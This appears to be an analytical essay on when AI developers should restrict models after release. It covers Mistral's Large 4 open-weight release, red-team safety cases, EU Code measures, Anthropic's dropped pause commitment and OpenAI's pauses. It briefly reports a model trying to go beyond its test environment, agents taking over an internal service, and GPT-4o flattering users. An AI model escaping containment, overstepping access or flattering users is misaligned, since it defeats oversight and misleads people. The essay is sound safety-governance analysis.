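The French company Mistral offered its Large 4 model first as a hosted preview, which opened on 6 October, and then as open weights. Its changelog listed the weights as "coming soon", and CNA's *France's Mistral announces new AI model* gave 27 October as the planned date. Until then, some cybersecurity experts and state authorities could test a version with fewer safety barriers. Testing such a version is useful before an open-weight release because users can train refusals away. CNA also reported that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment and that Mistral had contained the attempts with software.

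Mistral published the weights on 29 October. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* describes the released model as an upgrade from the preview and says tests with governments and companies helped improve its performance. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, Mistral concedes that the model could make real attacks easier and says it adapted its safeguards. Mistral also reports that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, but this is weak evidence of safety because anyone can retrain the model.

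The hosted preview could have given Mistral a chance to stop before releasing the weights, but the reported plan tied the release to a date, not a test result. The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end* reported that testing with vetted partners and state authorities was still under way when Mistral announced the schedule. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* said the weights were due after security tests but didn't say what result would have held them back.

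The preview also used an earlier version of the model than the one people can now download. ITPro quotes Mistral as saying that the training run behind the preview was still in progress. Any capability the model gained between preview and release reduces the margin, unless Mistral tested the final version as thoroughly.

The preview was also too short to be very reassuring. Suppose that if the model had crossed the threshold, monitoring would have a 50% chance of revealing it within three months. In the 23 days between the preview and the release of the weights, that chance is about 16%. If monitoring found nothing in that time, an initial 10% estimate that the model had crossed the threshold would fall only to 8.5%.

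Mistral has a serious argument for open weights. In its announcement, reported by ITPro, it said that defenders often have to prove a flaw is real, and that the filters of closed models can block this work. Mistral says Large 4 solved 93% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra scored near zero because they refused. Organisations that run the model themselves also cannot lose access to it. But Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told reporters that once the model is out, "it's impossible to contain access." That puts r close to zero in the formula, so the only remaining protection is the margin that Mistral established before 29 October.

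### Connecting red-team results to action

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a developer could use continued testing to decide when to restrict a hosted model. In the example, the model would help attackers if it had no safeguards, so an inability argument has already failed. The developer has to show that its safeguards keep the risk below a fixed limit.

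Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team rewarded for getting past the safeguards tries to obtain useful answers. The developer records how many requests each member gets answered over time. It leaves their accounts open so that the search isn't interrupted, but adds to each member's recorded time the delay that bans would cause a real attacker. A separate team estimates how long it takes to get a new account.

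The developer then converts these times into an estimate of risk. Let a be the number of attempts at misuse a year, d the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of how long attackers are willing to work, and p(t) the chance of success after working for time t. The expected annual damage is

R = a · d ∫₀^∞ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates R for a world with the safeguarded model and for a world without it. The difference is the risk the release adds.

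The safeguards reduce R by making attackers spend more time. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and would use five a day, so the work takes 20 days with an unprotected model. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the attacker needs 80 days to reach the same chance of success. If 30% of attackers would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 80, the safeguards stop five in six of those who would otherwise have got that far.

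Clymer and colleagues add three rules for acting on the estimate:

- The developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the limit.
- The red team keeps working after release, and may search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets as attackers would.
- If the estimate is heading above the limit, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

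To check whether a month is short enough, they simulate many deployments in which a jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard. In their example the risk takes three months to pass the limit, because the attackers are novices whose projects take a long time. The developer would therefore have two months to spare.

This is a better basis for a trigger than waiting for misuse, because the red team can give a warning before any attacker succeeds, and the warning is tied to a level of risk that the developer chose in advance. But the result depends on estimates of how many people will attempt an attack and how long they will persist. Clymer and colleagues take these estimates from expert judgement, and they call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They model attackers who have less than $30,000 and little relevant experience, and who spend more than two weeks on each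 attempt. Clymer and colleagues leave faster threats as an open problem.

The one-month deadline is also only a placeholder for what a developer can reliably achieve. OpenAI took 54 days to recognise the danger in its own agents' behaviour, which is within the simulation's three months but longer than the one-month deadline. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers practise their response before release, which would at least give them some evidence of how quickly they can act.

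A developer making an inability argument could use the same procedure. After release, its red team would keep trying to push the model towards the capability threshold, using each new tool that becomes public. The developer would then forecast when the elicitation gap will grow as large as the margin, and restrict the model before that happens.

### A safety argument that expires

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch an inability argument with a time limit. The hypothetical developer keeps one buffer for a year of expected gains from better prompts and software, and another for additional training that uses over 10% of the original computation. Once users exceed these buffers, the developer must prepare a new safety case. An AI assistant also monitors how people use the model and reports suspected violations to staff. Buhl and colleagues present this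 argument as an illustration and do not claim that it would be sufficient.

In the running example, a year of growth at 5% a month multiplies the task length by 1.8, so a one-year buffer allows a tested result of up to about 4.5 hours. If the argument expires after six months, the limit rises to 6 hours. A shorter period allows a thinner margin, as long as the developer restricts the model if it can't renew the argument. An expiry date would achieve nothing for an open-weight model, because copies would keep working after that date.

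### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The AI Office's Code of Practice contains many of the parts that a staged release needs. Measure 5.1 lists staged access as an example of a safeguard. A company can limit access to vetted users, widen it based on monitoring after release, or hold back the parameters at first. Mistral's preview resembles the last option, although news.at notes that the company's documents don't make clear how Large 4 is classified under EU rules.

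Under Measure 7.2, developers must explain to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable and give details of the safety margin. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. For example, a developer could state that its inability argument fails if anyone gets the model to complete 6-hour tasks.

If one of those conditions occurs, Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update its report. Other reasons for an update include a serious incident, a near miss, and a material gain in capability from new tools or more computation. Developers must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

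Measure 4.2 requires the developer to take appropriate measures before proceeding if the risk is no longer acceptable, or foreseeably soon won't be. These include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model "as necessary", adding safeguards and reassessing the risk. The duty to act early matters when the margin is thin, because a developer that waits until users reach the threshold has no time left to respond.

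The Code lets the developer decide how strong a warning has to be, and says only that updates should take a "reasonable amount of time" after the developer learns of a problem. The rule for deliberate changes is stricter, because the developer must complete the new assessment before releasing the changed model. When users find a better way to elicit capabilities from the existing model, they can use it while the developer is still writing its update.

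The "trigger points" in Measure 1.2, such as when the developer expands user access, only lead to additional light tests. A developer that wants a trigger to lead to a restriction has to add that rule itself.

### Whether developers act on warnings

A developer pays most of the cost of restricting its model but would bear only part of the harm that the restriction prevents. Suppose a restriction would cost the developer $50 million, the possible harm is $10 billion, and the developer would bear 5% of that harm through lawsuits and lost business. Society benefits from the restriction if the chance that the warning is real is above 0.5%, but the developer benefits only if it is above 10%.

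Staged release can narrow this difference. If only 1% of eventual customers have access, a restriction might cost $500,000, and the developer would benefit from acting on a warning with a 0.1% chance of being real. This assumes the early customers could do as much harm as the general public, which vetting should make less likely. The developer is still much more likely to act on a doubtful warning at this stage than after it has built a large business around the model.

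#### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, consisted largely of "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, Anthropic had to add stricter safeguards, and it implied that it would pause if it could not add them in time. In version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, the company dropped the commitment to pause.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that the old commitment was weaker than many people had thought. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent protections. Anthropic's main reason for the change was that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead. It also argued that the policy had given it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because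 doing so would require very costly measures or even a pause.

The thresholds had also been hard to apply. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were already available by the time such studies ended. In these cases, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, which it could do at reasonable cost.

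Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have damaged its reputation. But they prefer the new version to a promise the company wouldn't keep, and they had already doubted that it would pause. They also value the company's new Risk Reports, which explain why Anthropic considers it acceptable to proceed.

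Anthropic's experience suggests that a trigger is weak if it combines an ambiguous threshold with a very burdensome response. A company has a stronger incentive to keep to a trigger that uses a measurable result and begins with a smaller restriction. Risk Reports do not replace such a trigger, because they appear only every three to six months and do not automatically lead to a restriction. In the running example, a margin of 1.6 could last only five months if task length grew by 10% a month.

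#### OpenAI's pauses and the GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI acted quickly when tests suggested that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. In its statement of 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it had reached this conclusion the previous night, based on evaluations from the preceding days. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security controls and extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training. The threshold, which OpenAI had fixed in advance, led to action even though nobody was certain that the model had crossed it.

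The threshold still leaves room for judgement. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It can also reach it by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Evaluators could reasonably disagree about how many systems count as "many" or which ones count as "hardened".

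Later in August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it gathered more evidence about model behaviour from smaller runs.

These pauses are good evidence that a leading developer will accept delays for safety. But OpenAI gave the Hugging Face attack as one of the two reasons, so part of the warning came from harm that had already happened. When it found in early July that agents had taken over an internal service, it resumed the tests within two days. The company also decided on the later training pause as events unfolded, and acknowledged that it needed an approach beyond its existing framework.

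OpenAI's reversal of its April 2025 GPT-4o update, which had made the model flatter users, was faster and less disruptive. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to restore the previous version on 28 April. The old version was ready to use, and customers lost little by going back to it. OpenAI later admitted that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it had gone ahead because its other tests and trial users' responses looked good. A rule fixed in advance might have required OpenAI to investigate the testers' concerns before the launch.

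### A comparison with drug approval

Medicine has a longer record of approving products on incomplete evidence and checking them later. Under accelerated approval, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug for a serious condition based on its effect on a measure reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company usually has to confirm the benefit in a later trial.

In February 2011, the FDA used this process to approve Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. In 2019, a confirmatory trial with about 1,700 women found no significant benefit. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval in October 2020, but the manufacturer objected, and the FDA didn't withdraw it until April 2023. By then Makena had been on the market for twelve years, including about four after the trial.

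The delay had two causes. The confirmatory trial took years to produce a result, and the drug stayed on the market while the FDA and the company argued about it. Congress addressed both in December 2022. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants approval. It must set the trial's conditions by the date of approval, and companies must report progress about every six months. The law also gives the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

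An AI developer could do the same by hiring outside teams before release to start eliciting the model's capabilities on the first day. It would then not depend on volunteers who may never test the most dangerous abilities. It could also agree that access stays restricted during any dispute about the results, so that it can't keep the model on the market longer by arguing.

The comparison is less helpful in other respects. The FDA is independent of the companies it regulates, whereas an AI developer often judges its own warnings. A trial can measure a drug's benefit in a known group of patients, but a developer can't recruit a representative sample of attackers. Even the faster procedure would help little if it took a year, because users may exhaust a thin margin within months.

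### What a credible trigger has to specify

A trigger needs an indicator, a level, a deadline, an action and someone who decides. If any of these is missing, the developer can accept that a warning is serious and still do nothing for weeks. The table gives an example for a hosted model that completed 5-hour tasks in tests, where the threshold is 8 hours.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | The longest task that any outside team gets the model to complete, including three teams that the developer pays |
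| Level | 6.3 hours |
| Deadline | Two days to check the result and five more to act on it |
| Action | Only vetted customers keep access; the developer withdraws the model if it can't make a new safety argument within 30 days |
| Who decides | A named executive with no responsibility for research or products; only a board committee can overrule the decision, and it must publish its reasons |

The separation in the last row follows Measure 8.1 of the EU's Code, which describes an arrangement where the executive who supports and monitors risk management does not also run research or products. A company could still pressure that executive, but it would have to do so openly if the restriction took effect by default and the board had to explain any exception.

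Without paid teams, a developer can avoid a trigger by not looking for the result that would set it off. The teams should use the same test as before release, so that nobody can dismiss a high score as the result of a different test. The developer should also publish the trigger in advance, or at least give it to a regulator. Otherwise outsiders can't tell whether the developer has quietly changed it.

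The developer can calculate the trigger level from the margin it needs. Suppose a month can pass between a team's first success and an effective restriction, during which task length grows by 5%. A new tool might also add 20% at once. The level can then be no higher than 8/(1.05 × 1.2), or about 6.3 hours. If attackers may secretly be 10% ahead of the outside teams, the maximum falls to about 5.8 hours.

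At 5% growth a month, the best users would reach 6.3 hours after about five months, so the developer should expect the trigger to fire during the model's normal period of use and plan for this in its customer contracts. The trigger may fire while the model is still harmless, which is another reason to begin with a restriction that customers can tolerate.

However good its monitoring is, the developer in this example also needs a margin of at least a factor of 1.26 at release, because users can get that much more out of the model before a restriction takes effect. If the true threshold could be as low as 6 hours, the level would have to be about 4.8 hours, and the model would already have passed it in testing.
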